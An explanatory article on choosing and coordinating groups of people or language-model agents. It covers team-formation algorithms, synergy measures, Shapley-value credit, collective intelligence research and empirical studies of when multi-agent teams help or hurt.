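# Forming effective groups computationally: choosing members and getting them to work together

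## What it means to form a group by computation

Computational group formation means using a program to decide who should work together on a task. The candidates may be people, robots or software. A university might use such a program to sort students into project teams, and a company might use one to decide which language models should share a programming job. Computer scientists mostly call the subject "team formation", and game theorists study their own version of it, in which the groups are called "coalitions".

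*Computational Group Selection*, a short paper by Saxena (2021), proposed a model that would pick people who have the skills a job needs and who together are "bigger than the sum of their parts". The model could choose a whole group, such as a school's incoming class, or add a few people to an existing one, such as a software developer to a product team. People still make nearly all of these choices by hand, which takes a lot of work. Harvard alone received more than 57,000 applications in 2021. Saxena left open what makes the members of a productive group work well together and what data would reveal it. The paper also left open how to test such a model, how to keep it from repeating the biases of human selectors, and how its choices would change who applies in later years.

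### Two fields that worked apart

Saxena also reported knowing of only two works that took a computational approach to forming teams, though there were many more. The two were a 2011 dissertation on collaboration in teams of five and a 2017 study of how large a design team should be and how often its members should interact.

In 2009, twelve years before Saxena, Lappas, Liu and Terzi's *Finding a Team of Experts in Social Networks* posed the first of Saxena's two cases as a computational problem: given a task, a pool of individuals with different skills and a network recording who gets on with whom, find the subset that should do the task. For the second case, *Replacing the Irreplaceable* (2014) offered fast algorithms for recommending a new member for an existing team. A review of technology for group formation by Harris, Gómez-Zará and DeChurch (2019) screened more than 2,000 candidate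 works and kept 35. Lyutskanova's *Systematic Literature Review on the Team Formation Problem* (2024) searched two large databases and found 3,539 papers, of which 405 survived screening. Some of those papers postdate Saxena, but the literature already existed in 2021.

Vocabulary may partly explain how someone could miss this. In *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams*, Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues (2016) surveyed research from computer science and organisational psychology (the study of people at work), which had developed separately, and found that the two fields used "team formation" differently. Most computer scientists use it to mean deciding who is in the team. Psychologists use it to mean the later stage, when the members learn to work together and settle their roles. The survey calls the first step composition and the second formation.

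The computer scientists had studied algorithms for forming teams. Andrejczuk and colleagues tabulate 21 of their papers, all from 2012 to 2016, and 14 of these deal at least partly with team composition. The programs look for, for example, the cheapest team with the required skills, or a "k-robust" team, which can lose any k members and still finish the job. To make such problems tractable, the researchers simplified the candidates considerably. In most of the models, an agent either has a skill or lacks it, and the model ignores how well the agent does the work. Skills stay fixed over time, and the program is usually given all of them in advance, though many companies have no such record of their staff's skills. Most models also assume that everyone will work as well as they can. Only one of the 21 papers combines skill with personality to choose members, and 17 leave out the setting in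 which the team works.

Psychologists had studied much of what these models omit. They measured how a team's performance varies with its members' cognitive ability and personality, and with motivation, rewards and the culture of the organisation around it. They treated ability as something that grows with practice and fades without it. Some of their findings conflict with how the algorithms judge teams. For example, a team that is overqualified for its task tends to lose motivation, and its work gets worse or never gets finished, but a program that only checks whether the required skills are present would rate that team as good. The psychologists' results gave managers rules of thumb for building teams by hand, but not a procedure. The psychologists paid no attention to the algorithms, and they had no clear mapping from people's abilities to types of task, which the computer models need as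 an input.

The two fields shared one conclusion, that a team does best when its members differ. The psychological evidence supported this for differences in education and expertise, but showed no clear relation for traits such as age, gender or ethnicity.

*Optimizing Team Staffing* (Boyce-Jacino and Harrington, 2022), a review for the US Army Research Institute, collected 43 algorithmic approaches and found the two streams of research still largely distinct. It also reports that first sergeants make the final placement of new soldiers in the Army, often by intuition. *The Team Formation Problem in Education*, a review of 35 studies on assigning students to teams, describes the problem as insufficiently understood after decades of fragmented research.

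Saxena was wrong about the methods but closer to right about the central question. Plenty of programs could select a group by some criterion, but it was unclear whether the criterion captured what makes a group more than the sum of its parts. When the survey by Andrejczuk and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2018, it still listed as an open question whether adding up individual capabilities is enough to predict how a team performs.

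### The problem written down

An agent is anything that perceives, decides and acts, such as a program, a robot or a person. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools and memory and can exchange messages with other agents. A group is any set of agents whose work is connected, and a team is a group with a shared goal. The pool is the set of candidates for membership. Composition means deciding who is in the group, and coordination means arranging the members' actions so that they fit together.

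The last piece is a value function, which game theorists call a characteristic function. It is a rule that gives each possible group a number for how well that group would do. Write N for the pool, S for a group drawn from it, and v(S) for the group's value at the task in hand. The basic problem is then:

Choose S from N to maximise v(S), subject to:

- size: S has at most k members;
- cost: the members of S together cost no more than a budget B;
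- skills: for every skill the task requires, at least one member of S has it.

Boyce-Jacino and Harrington describe the computational literature in the same way, as a pool of candidates, a set of constraints and an objective function. Saxena's second case, in which a group G is already in place, needs only a small change. The program looks for the newcomers A that make v(G and A together) as large as possible. Other versions form many groups at once from one pool. *Multi-team Formation System for Collaborative Crowdsourcing* (2025) handles skills, budget, team size and worker compatibility together. It warns that a program that fills one team after another can use up people needed for a later task.

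A group's value depends on its purpose as well as its members. Saxena notes that a company wants a product delivered on time, while a university wants students who will learn from one another. The best group from the same pool of people could therefore be different for each.

If v(S) is the sum of the members' individual scores, it ignores overlap in what they can do, so the group with the highest total may not be the best one. Suppose a team of two takes a ten-question quiz and gets a question right whenever either member knows the answer. Ana can answer questions 1 to 7, Ben 1 to 6, and Chloe only 8 to 10. Ana and Ben have the highest individual scores, but together they can answer only seven questions, while Ana and Chloe can answer all ten.

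| Pair | Individual scores added up | v(S), questions the pair gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 13 | 7 |
| Ana and Chloe | 10 | 10 |
| Ben and Chloe | 9 | 9 |

A selector who ranks the candidates by individual score and takes the top two, Ana and Ben, ends up with the worst pair. Ben knows nothing that Ana doesn't, so pairing him with her adds nothing to her score. Chloe is by far the weakest candidate, with half of Ben's score, but both of the better pairs include her. Pairing her with Ana adds three questions to Ana's score.

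In this example, no pair scores more than the sum of its members' scores, but in other tasks a pair can. If an online shop needs both a database and a web page, and one programmer can build only the database and the other only the web page, then either one's work alone is worth nothing, but together they can build a working shop. A pair can also score lower than its members' combined knowledge would allow. If Ana is confident but wrong about questions 8 to 10 and talks Chloe out of her correct answers, the score of the best pair in the table drops from ten to seven.

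### Why it is hard to solve

The first difficulty is that **v is unknown**. In the quiz, one can read v(S) off a table because someone made the table up, but nobody has such a table for real candidates. Sabbatella (2025), in *MALBO*, studies how to choose a language model for each role in a team, and treats the team's performance as a black box that can only be measured by running the team on representative tasks. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They wrote the design of a programming team as an optimisation much like the one above, choosing the lead model, the worker model, the number of workers and the stage of the work at which the lead delegates, so as to get the highest reward within a budget. They then set the exact problem aside as infeasible, because each configuration needs a full benchmark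 run. Their main benchmark has 200 tasks, in each of which the agents must rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. They ran each task three times, so learning the value of one configuration takes 600 runs. The problem is worse with human candidates, because an employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

Programs therefore maximise a stand-in for v, and the choice of stand-in strongly affects which group they pick. Lappas and colleagues used how hard it would be for the members to communicate, estimated from their social network. *BAMAS* (2025), a method for picking a set of language models within a budget, uses each model's rank on a public leaderboard. It converts the ranks into weights so that one model from a higher tier always counts for more than any group of lower-tier models the budget could buy. This makes the selection easy to compute,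 but under such a rule Chloe's three questions in the quiz could never make up for her low rank, whatever the other candidates knew. *BAMAS* also chooses how the models will collaborate, but only after it has settled which models are available to the group.

Even with a perfect way of measuring v, **there are too many possible groups to try**. Each candidate is either in or out, so a pool of n candidates contains 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty one. For 30 candidates, that is more than a billion. Limiting the group's size can still leave too many, since there are over 75 million ways to choose five people from a hundred. Sabbatella notes that assigning M models to N roles gives Mᴺ possible teams, because the same model can fill several roles. Ten models and four roles make 10,000 teams, and testing them one after another at an hour each would take more than a year. Practical methods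 must therefore find a good group after looking at a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

The optimisation as written does not address the remaining difficulty, which is that **a well-chosen group can still work badly**. The notation v(S) gives one number to each set of members, as if performance depended only on who is in the group. Experiments by Samway and colleagues show that it also depends on how the members coordinate. In one comparison, the lead and all its workers were copies of the same strong model. Some leads waited for each worker to finish, while others carried on with their own work. With only minimal instructions, the second arrangement scored about 6 points lower. The leads often acted on partial results or ended the task while workers were still busy. Telling them to collect every report before doing either closed the gap without any change to the models.

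The same experiments included a team with a strong lead and much cheaper workers. When the cheap workers explored the program and planned, the team achieved nearly half of the gain that an all-strong team had over a lone strong agent, for about 14% of the added cost. When they wrote the code instead, the team did worse than the strong agent alone. A group's value therefore depends on how its members work together as well as who they are, so v(S) is well defined only once the way of working is fixed. A program that learned v from one way of working could easily pick the wrong members for another.

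Human groups also depend on how they are organised. Andrejczuk and colleagues report from the psychological literature that an organisation that promotes internal competition pushes its staff to withhold information. A selector could therefore pick the same excellent people for two firms and get a good team in only one.

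## Measuring what a group adds and what each member contributes

A program can search for a good group only if someone has defined what counts as good. A team that solves 80 of 100 problems has done well if each member would have solved 50 alone, but badly if one of them would have solved 90. Researchers therefore compare a team's score with what its members can do without the team, and their judgment of the team depends heavily on which comparison they choose.

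### Four comparisons

Suppose three agents each try the same ten problems alone:

| Member | Problems solved alone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| B | 1 to 5, and 8 | 6 |
| C | 1 to 3, 8 and 9 | 5 |

Nobody solves problem 10. The three then form a team that decides by majority vote, so it gets a problem right when at least two of them do. At least two members solve problems 1 to 5 and problem 8, so the team scores 6.

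The easiest test for a team is to outscore its average member, which organisational psychology calls weak synergy. The vote fails this test because the average member also scores 6. Poor members make the test easier to pass by lowering the average. If a fourth agent joined and left every answer blank, the vote would still score 6 but the average would drop to 4.5, so the team would pass without solving any more problems.

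It is harder to match the best member. A team that does so, or does better, has strong synergy. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) measure how far a team falls short of this with the relative synergy gap:

relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

For the vote, the gap is (7 − 6) / 7, or about 14%. A gap of zero means the team equalled its best member, and a negative gap means it did better. On tasks scored by errors, the numerator is the team's errors minus the best member's. The comparison is slightly unfair to the team because we know who the best member is only after seeing the results, and a user who had to pick one agent beforehand might have picked B.

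In another way the comparison favors the team too much, because a team of three uses roughly three times as much computing as A alone. A could use that budget to try each problem several times or to reason for longer. The table doesn't show how many problems A would then solve, so finding out takes a separate test. If A would solve 8, a team that also solves 8 has gained nothing from having three members, although it beats A's original 7. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had the strongest member of a team work alone through the same stages as the team, on about the team's total budget. That member's average score on five mathematics and physics benchmarks rose from 48.8% to 58.7%.

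The strictest of the usual comparisons is coverage, the share of problems that at least one member solves alone. In the example it is 9 out of 10. A team would reach it if it picked a correct answer whenever one of its members had one. Psychologists have held human teams to the same standard since the 1950s, under the name "truth wins".

Coverage is always at least as high as the best member's score, which is always at least as high as the average. A single agent with the whole budget could score anywhere in this order, even above coverage. Coverage overstates a group's ability on multiple-choice tests because it counts lucky guesses. If n members each have an independent chance p of getting a question right, the expected coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so three agents guessing at random among four options would average 58%.

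A team can exceed its coverage. On problem 10, for example, A might have the right method but make an arithmetic error that B catches. The team studied by Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues scored 66.7%, against coverage of 59.0%. But extra attempts can also produce answers that nobody found the first time, so a team that exceeds its coverage should also be tested with the equal-budget comparison.

### Dividing the credit

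None of these comparisons shows which members are responsible for the result. The natural measure is a member's marginal contribution, which is how much v rises when the member joins. For a group S without member i, this is v(S with i) − v(S).

Let v be coverage, counted in problems. B adds six problems when B is the first to join, one when A is already there, two when only C is, and none when both are. B's contribution thus depends on who joined earlier, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one order to another. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average over all possible orders:

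| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With n members, the same calculation can run over groups instead of orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

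*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies the method to teams of language models, gives three reasons for calling this division fair. Members who contribute equally get equal credit, a member who never changes the result gets none, and the credits add up to the group's total, which is 9 here. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these three conditions and also makes a member's credit for two separate tasks together equal the sum of the credits for each.

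For coverage, these properties simplify the calculation. Each solved problem is worth one point, split equally among the members who can solve it. B gets a third of a point for each of problems 1 to 3 and half a point for each of problems 4, 5 and 8, for a total of 2.5. C solves one problem fewer than B but also gets 2.5, because it is the only member that solves problem 9.

B is easier to replace than C. Removing C lowers coverage from 9 to 8, while removing B leaves it at 9, because A or C solves each problem that B solves. Suppose a newcomer, D, can solve only problem 10. Coverage rises to 10 if D replaces B, stays at 9 if D replaces C, and falls to 8 if D replaces A. The Shapley value is a way to share a reward among people who have already done the work. The choice of whom to replace should instead depend on how much each member adds to the others who would stay.

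That figure also has a weakness, because it changes whenever a member leaves. Once C has gone, B is the only one left who can solve problem 8. If two members are exact duplicates, removing either one takes nothing away from the group, but a manager who relied on their figures and dismissed both members could lose something essential.

The choice of v matters here too. Coverage assumes that the team always recognises a correct answer. If A, C and D decide by majority vote instead, they solve only problems 1 to 3, half as many as the original team. B seemed superfluous under coverage, but in a vote B provides the necessary second vote for correct answers that only one other member has.

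Coverage also never falls when someone joins, so no member can have a negative value. Actual performance can fall, for instance when a confident newcomer talks the others out of correct answers. If v is the team's actual score, a harmful member can have a negative Shapley value, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* uses the sign to identify such members.

### Estimating contributions without running every group

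If v is coverage, each member has to attempt the problems only once, but if v is the score of the team working together, measuring it for every possible group means running every group. The number of groups roughly doubles with each added member, and twenty members can form more than a million groups. Language models' results also vary between runs, so each group has to be run several times.

Random sampling reduces this work. A program draws a random order, adds the members one by one, records how much v changes each time, and averages the changes over many orders. Two hundred orders of twenty members need at most 4,000 group scores instead of a million. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Clear differences between members appear early, but it may take a very long time to separate members who are nearly tied.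 Even 4,000 scores can be too many when each one takes hundreds of runs, as it did for Samway and colleagues.

Of the familiar methods, leave-one-out takes the least computation. It runs the full team and then the team without each member in turn. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested it in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, on 50 medical questions that three agents answered together. Leave-one-out took about 55 model calls per question, while exact Shapley values took about 96. The two methods' rankings of the agents agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.575, where 1 would mean the same order every time. One likely reason is that leave-one-out underrates both agents when two supply the same essential information.

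Jiang and colleagues propose working from the record of a single run instead. A language model traces each point that earned marks in the final answer back to the agents' statements that support it. If agent B found evidence and agent E wrote the conclusion from it, they share the credit, and an agent that only reworded the evidence gets nothing. This took about 14 calls per question, and the results had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the exact values. The test suited the method because the three agents worked on separate parts of each question and their results were then simply put together.

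Four more complicated workflows had no exact values to compare with, so the researchers planted false information in one agent's work at a time and measured how far the team's score fell. The agents with the most credit were mostly also the ones whose errors did the most damage. The exceptions were agents that contributed little of substance but were placed where they could ruin the result. An agent with low credit may therefore still need to be reliable.

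Other systems let the members judge one another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built one called DyLAN, which they describe in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*. It begins with a trial in which all the candidates work on the task over several rounds and see each other's previous answers. The scoring goes as follows:

1. In each round, every agent rates the others' previous answers from 1 to 5. The program rescales each agent's ratings so that they sum to 1.
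2. After the last round, the agents that agree on the final answer share one unit of credit equally. In programming tasks, those whose code has no syntax errors share it.
3. The program passes the credit backwards. An agent's credit in one round is the sum, over the agents that rated it in the next round, of each rater's own credit times the rating it gave.
4. The program adds up each agent's credit over all rounds and keeps the agents with the highest totals.

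If two agents each hold half a unit in the last round and rated an earlier answer 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling, the agent that gave that answer receives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and one trial is enough to score all the candidates.

In one test, the candidates were seven copies of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, each instructed to act as a mathematician, a lawyer, a doctor or another specialist. On five subjects from a general-knowledge benchmark, all seven together answered 63.5% of questions correctly. Four chosen at random scored 64.8%, four that GPT-4 chose from the role descriptions scored 66.7%, and the four with the highest DyLAN scores reached 73.6%. In programming, using DyLAN to choose eight of twelve agents raised the success rate from 76.2% to 82.9%. DyLAN kept the agents that could run tests or check syntax, which GPT-4 had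 not chosen. Choosing agents by their scores on a tenth of the problems worked almost as well as using scores from all of them.

These results show that the ratings helped to choose a team, but not that they measured contribution. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing the ratings with a simplified Shapley value in teams of three. DyLAN's scores were closer to the Shapley values than equal shares would have been when at least one agent's role matched the subject, and slightly further away when none did. Peer ratings seem to work when some member knows enough to judge, and to fail when no one does, which is when a user would most want a warning. The second step is also a reason for caution, because if A and B agree on the same wrong answer to problem 9, they share all of the final credit, and C, who was right, starts with none.

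### Whether groups of people have a general ability

Twenty employees can form about a million different teams, which is too many to test. Psychologists have instead tried testing a group on a few short tasks and using the result to predict how it will do on others. This works for individuals because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether the same holds for groups.

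They assigned 699 people at random to groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, and then played draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people took a wider range of tests and finished with an architectural design task.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. Factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying quantities that could account for a set of correlations, produced one dominant factor, which the researchers named c, for collective intelligence. It accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, compared with 30% to 50% in typical intelligence tests for individuals. The 43% is less striking than it sounds,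 because the first factor would account for at least 20% even if the five tests were unrelated, and an average correlation of 0.28 among them is enough to bring it to about 42%.

More importantly, a group's c score predicted its results, with a correlation of 0.52 for draughts and 0.28 for the design task. Members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18 with each result, which was not statistically significant. Groups scored higher on c when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). The proportion of women also correlated with c (0.23), largely because the women did better on the photograph test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

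Woolley later linked c to whether a team does better than its best member, in a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Emerging Understandings of Group-Related Characteristics*. Business students took four exams alone and then again as teams. Teams with high c consistently did better than their best member, while teams with low c did no better half the time.

Other researchers have questioned this finding. Barlow and Dennis tested 86 groups that worked online, and only half of the correlations between their tasks were positive. They concluded that collective intelligence "is not necessarily present in virtual groups", as LSE Business Review's headline (2017) put it. Bates and Gupta did find a general factor in three studies, but the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, which would mean that c is mostly individual intelligence. In *The Structure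 of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples, five of them from Woolley's team, and judged that the data did not support a general factor across a wide range of tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) disputed this in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups in *g versus c*. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the collective intelligence factor, c, but every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. Across eight samples, seven of them from Woolley's team, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on a later task. Average IQ correlated at only 0.06 with later performance in five samples, though three older meta-analyses had put that correlation at 0.28, about the same as for c. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

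The failures also have weaknesses. Rowe and colleagues point out that Barlow and Dennis used few tasks, with little evidence that they measured ability well. Correlations were strongest among tasks that psychologists had already validated for IQ tests.

In the same year, Woolley's team published its own meta-analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill and the composition of the group. The meta-analysis does not answer the complaint about replication. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) note in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies were the team's own, that about half of them were unpublished, and that the analysis left out other published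 tests. In their own experiment, which had only 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one.

Woolley's team has since re-examined the same 22 studies and now favours a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*).

Some groups are probably better than others across a range of similar tasks, but researchers dispute how wide that range is and how much of the advantage comes from the members' own ability. A correlation of 0.26 means that c accounts for about 7% of the differences between groups on a new task, so an employer choosing between two teams would probably learn more from a trial on the real work than from measuring c. A program that composes groups also can't measure c until the group exists, and a low score doesn't show which member to replace.

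## Deciding whether a task needs a group, and how large

Many tasks are best done by a single agent. Each additional agent costs money, needs to learn what the others already know, and may get in their way. A group may finish the job sooner, do it better, or complete more of it, but it can easily achieve one of these without the others.

### How much time a group can save

Part of almost every job has to happen in order. Nobody can test a program before someone has written it. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much this limits a machine with several processors, and the same formula applies to a group of agents:

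speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here s is the number of agents and p is the share of the work that they can do at the same time. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and several agents could split nine of those hours. Five agents would finish that part in 1.8 hours, but the rest would still take an hour, so the whole job would take 2.8 hours. Five agents are about 3.6 times as fast as one.

| Share of the work that can run in parallel | 2 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents | Upper limit |
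|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Amdahl's law leaves out the cost of coordination, which Neil Gunther later added:

speed-up = s / (1 + a(s − 1) + b·s(s − 1))

In this version, a is the share of the work that must happen in order, or 1 − p, and b is the time each additional agent adds for keeping everyone up to date, as a share of the time for the original job. If b is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.01, five agents are 3.1 times as fast as one, ten are 3.6 times as fast, and twenty are only 3.0 times as fast. When b is above zero, the group has a best size, but finding it requires a value for b, which usually means trying the group out.

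### Coding teams of one to five

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of the same language model. The teams had three coding jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated sales data, and a program for drawing vector graphics. Each job consisted of 20 small functions, with tests the researchers had written in advance.

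The researchers also varied how many of the functions depended on others. In the most parallel version of each job, 18 of the 20 functions were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each function needed the one before it, and in the most serial version, 16 formed such a chain. The table's three rows correspond to these versions. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 did every version five times at each team size.

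In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions to the agents beforehand, giving each chain to a single agent. As the law predicts, teams gained most on the parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones. But the median speed-up on the parallel jobs was only 2.19, while the law's upper limit is 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below the limit.

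The teams were probably further from the best possible speed than this comparison suggests. Amdahl's law assumes that the other agents are idle during the serial part, but here they could write independent functions while one agent worked through the chain. The maximum speed-up for such a job is the total work divided by the longest chain. If all 20 functions take equally long, two agents can do the mixed job twice as fast as one, with one agent writing the chain of ten and the other writing the ten independent functions. Amdahl's law gives a maximum speed-up of only 1.3 for two agents. A third agent wouldn't make the job any faster, because the chain would still take just as long.

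In the second experiment the agents chose their own functions, and the typical team was slower than a single agent. The median speed-up was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with preassigned work. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote teammates' finished functions, or tried to write a function before the ones it depended on. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Self-assigning teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything.

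Preassigned teams had a different weakness. When one agent was slow, its teammates could not take over its work, so they waited. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds per round, compared with 1.42 seconds in the self-assigning teams. The extra delay was too small to change the overall result.

The true gap between preassigned and self-assigning teams is probably wider than the experiment shows, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and dropped those that kept failing. All 91 reruns were of self-assigning teams. On the other hand, the preassigned teams received a perfect division of the work without having to work it out. The paper calls these teams centralised, but no agent led them, and the program that divided the work already knew every dependency. On a real project, a lead agent would first have to find the dependencies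 and might get some wrong.

The teams also used far more computing. On the serial jobs, preassigned teams used 5.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) as one agent and were 1.13 times as fast. Larger self-assigning teams used more tokens but were no faster. In one run on a mixed job, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many of these were an idle agent's congratulations to its teammate.

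### Whether a group does better work

Those experiments mainly measured speed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared success rates in 260 configurations, each of which combined a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, and held the tools, instructions and computing budget equal. They compared five ways of organising the work, which they call architectures:

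- one agent alone;
- independent agents, whose answers the system simply joins together;
- a centralised team, in which a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results;
- a decentralised team, in which the agents debate with one another;
- a hybrid team, with a lead agent and some direct messages among the others.

The last two columns below give the change relative to one agent's success rate, so the 81% for finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

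| Task | One agent's success rate | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office work, such as email and calendars | 63% | −11% | −1% |

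Results ranged from +80.8% to −70.0%, with an average of −0.3% across all the teams. The financial questions suited teams because one agent could read the news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes only a few steps, and each depends on the one before. The centralised team still split the task among three agents. One looked up the recipe and another checked the inventory, although the third agent, which did the only necessary work, had instant access to both.

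The equal budgets made this kind of waste more harmful. Each run had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning. A single agent spread them over about 7 turns and a hybrid team over about 44, so the team had roughly 110 tokens per turn instead of 670.

Kim and colleagues also conclude from the data that, as a rule of thumb, more agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on bug fixing and command-line jobs. These tests used only 20 tasks each, so a typical score could be off by some 20 percentage points.

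A single agent's low score isn't enough to justify a team. One agent did about equally well on finance and command-line jobs, but a centralised team did much better than the agent on finance and worse on command-line jobs. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time can improve by at most 11% in relative terms.

The 45% figure is uncertain. It comes from dividing two coefficients in a statistical model, 0.040 by 0.236, and the first is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The second describes how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent gets better. It failed both stricter checks, one of which allowed for the small number of benchmarks and the other for the number of effects tested. The single agent's score passed both, but its coefficient is positive, which mostly means that teams also do well on tasks that one agent finds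 easy. In the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

The 45% figure probably doesn't hold for current models. The nine models originally tested, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Kim and colleagues tried three newer ones on the web-search benchmark, and the pattern held. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. But the self-organising team that Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues tested on mathematics and physics is a counterexample. Its strongest member scored above 45% alone, and the team still beat that member even when that member had the whole team's budget. The size of the budget also matters, because a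 few messages use up much of 4,800 tokens but almost none of the millions that an agent may now spend on a long job.

The paper also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These are estimates, from the records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. The share of failed tasks rose far less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of one agent. Independent agents probably came out worst because nobody compared their answers before the system joined them together. Even a majority vote might have caught some of the mistakes.

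Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice, but accounted for only about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). An equation can rank the five architectures correctly even when its predicted success rates are wrong for all of them.

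The equation is less useful for an unfamiliar kind of task. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, reported an R² of 0.513 for an earlier version with four benchmarks, so adding two more made the fit noticeably worse. A much simpler equation, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, had an R² of 0.360, almost as high as the full version's. For each of the three newer models, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team did.

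### Covering more ground

Some jobs have no natural end, and a group may be useful because it can do more of the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of searching software for security holes with the model Claude Mythos Preview. In one, separate agents each searched a part of the code that researchers had chosen. In the other, 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum decided for themselves where to look in 15 open-source projects. These agents reviewed one another's findings, and another agent judged which were valid and new.

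The communicating group found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate agents found 21, but the group used about four times as many tokens (27 million against 6.5 million). The group found about 10 vulnerabilities per million tokens, and the separate agents found about 3. The separate agents had to search in the core directories, and roughly half of the group's finds lay outside them. Excluding those finds, the group's rate falls to about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate.

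The comparison doesn't show how much the communication helped. The group was also free to search wherever vulnerabilities seemed easiest to find, and that alone could explain much of its lead. A better test would give 45 agents the same freedom and budget but no forum.

The two methods together found 275 vulnerabilities, only 12 of which appeared on both lists. The group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found, which suggests that it missed many others. It was also still finding new ones at a roughly constant rate throughout the run. A larger group would probably have found more in a search like this, and a user could reasonably run both methods.

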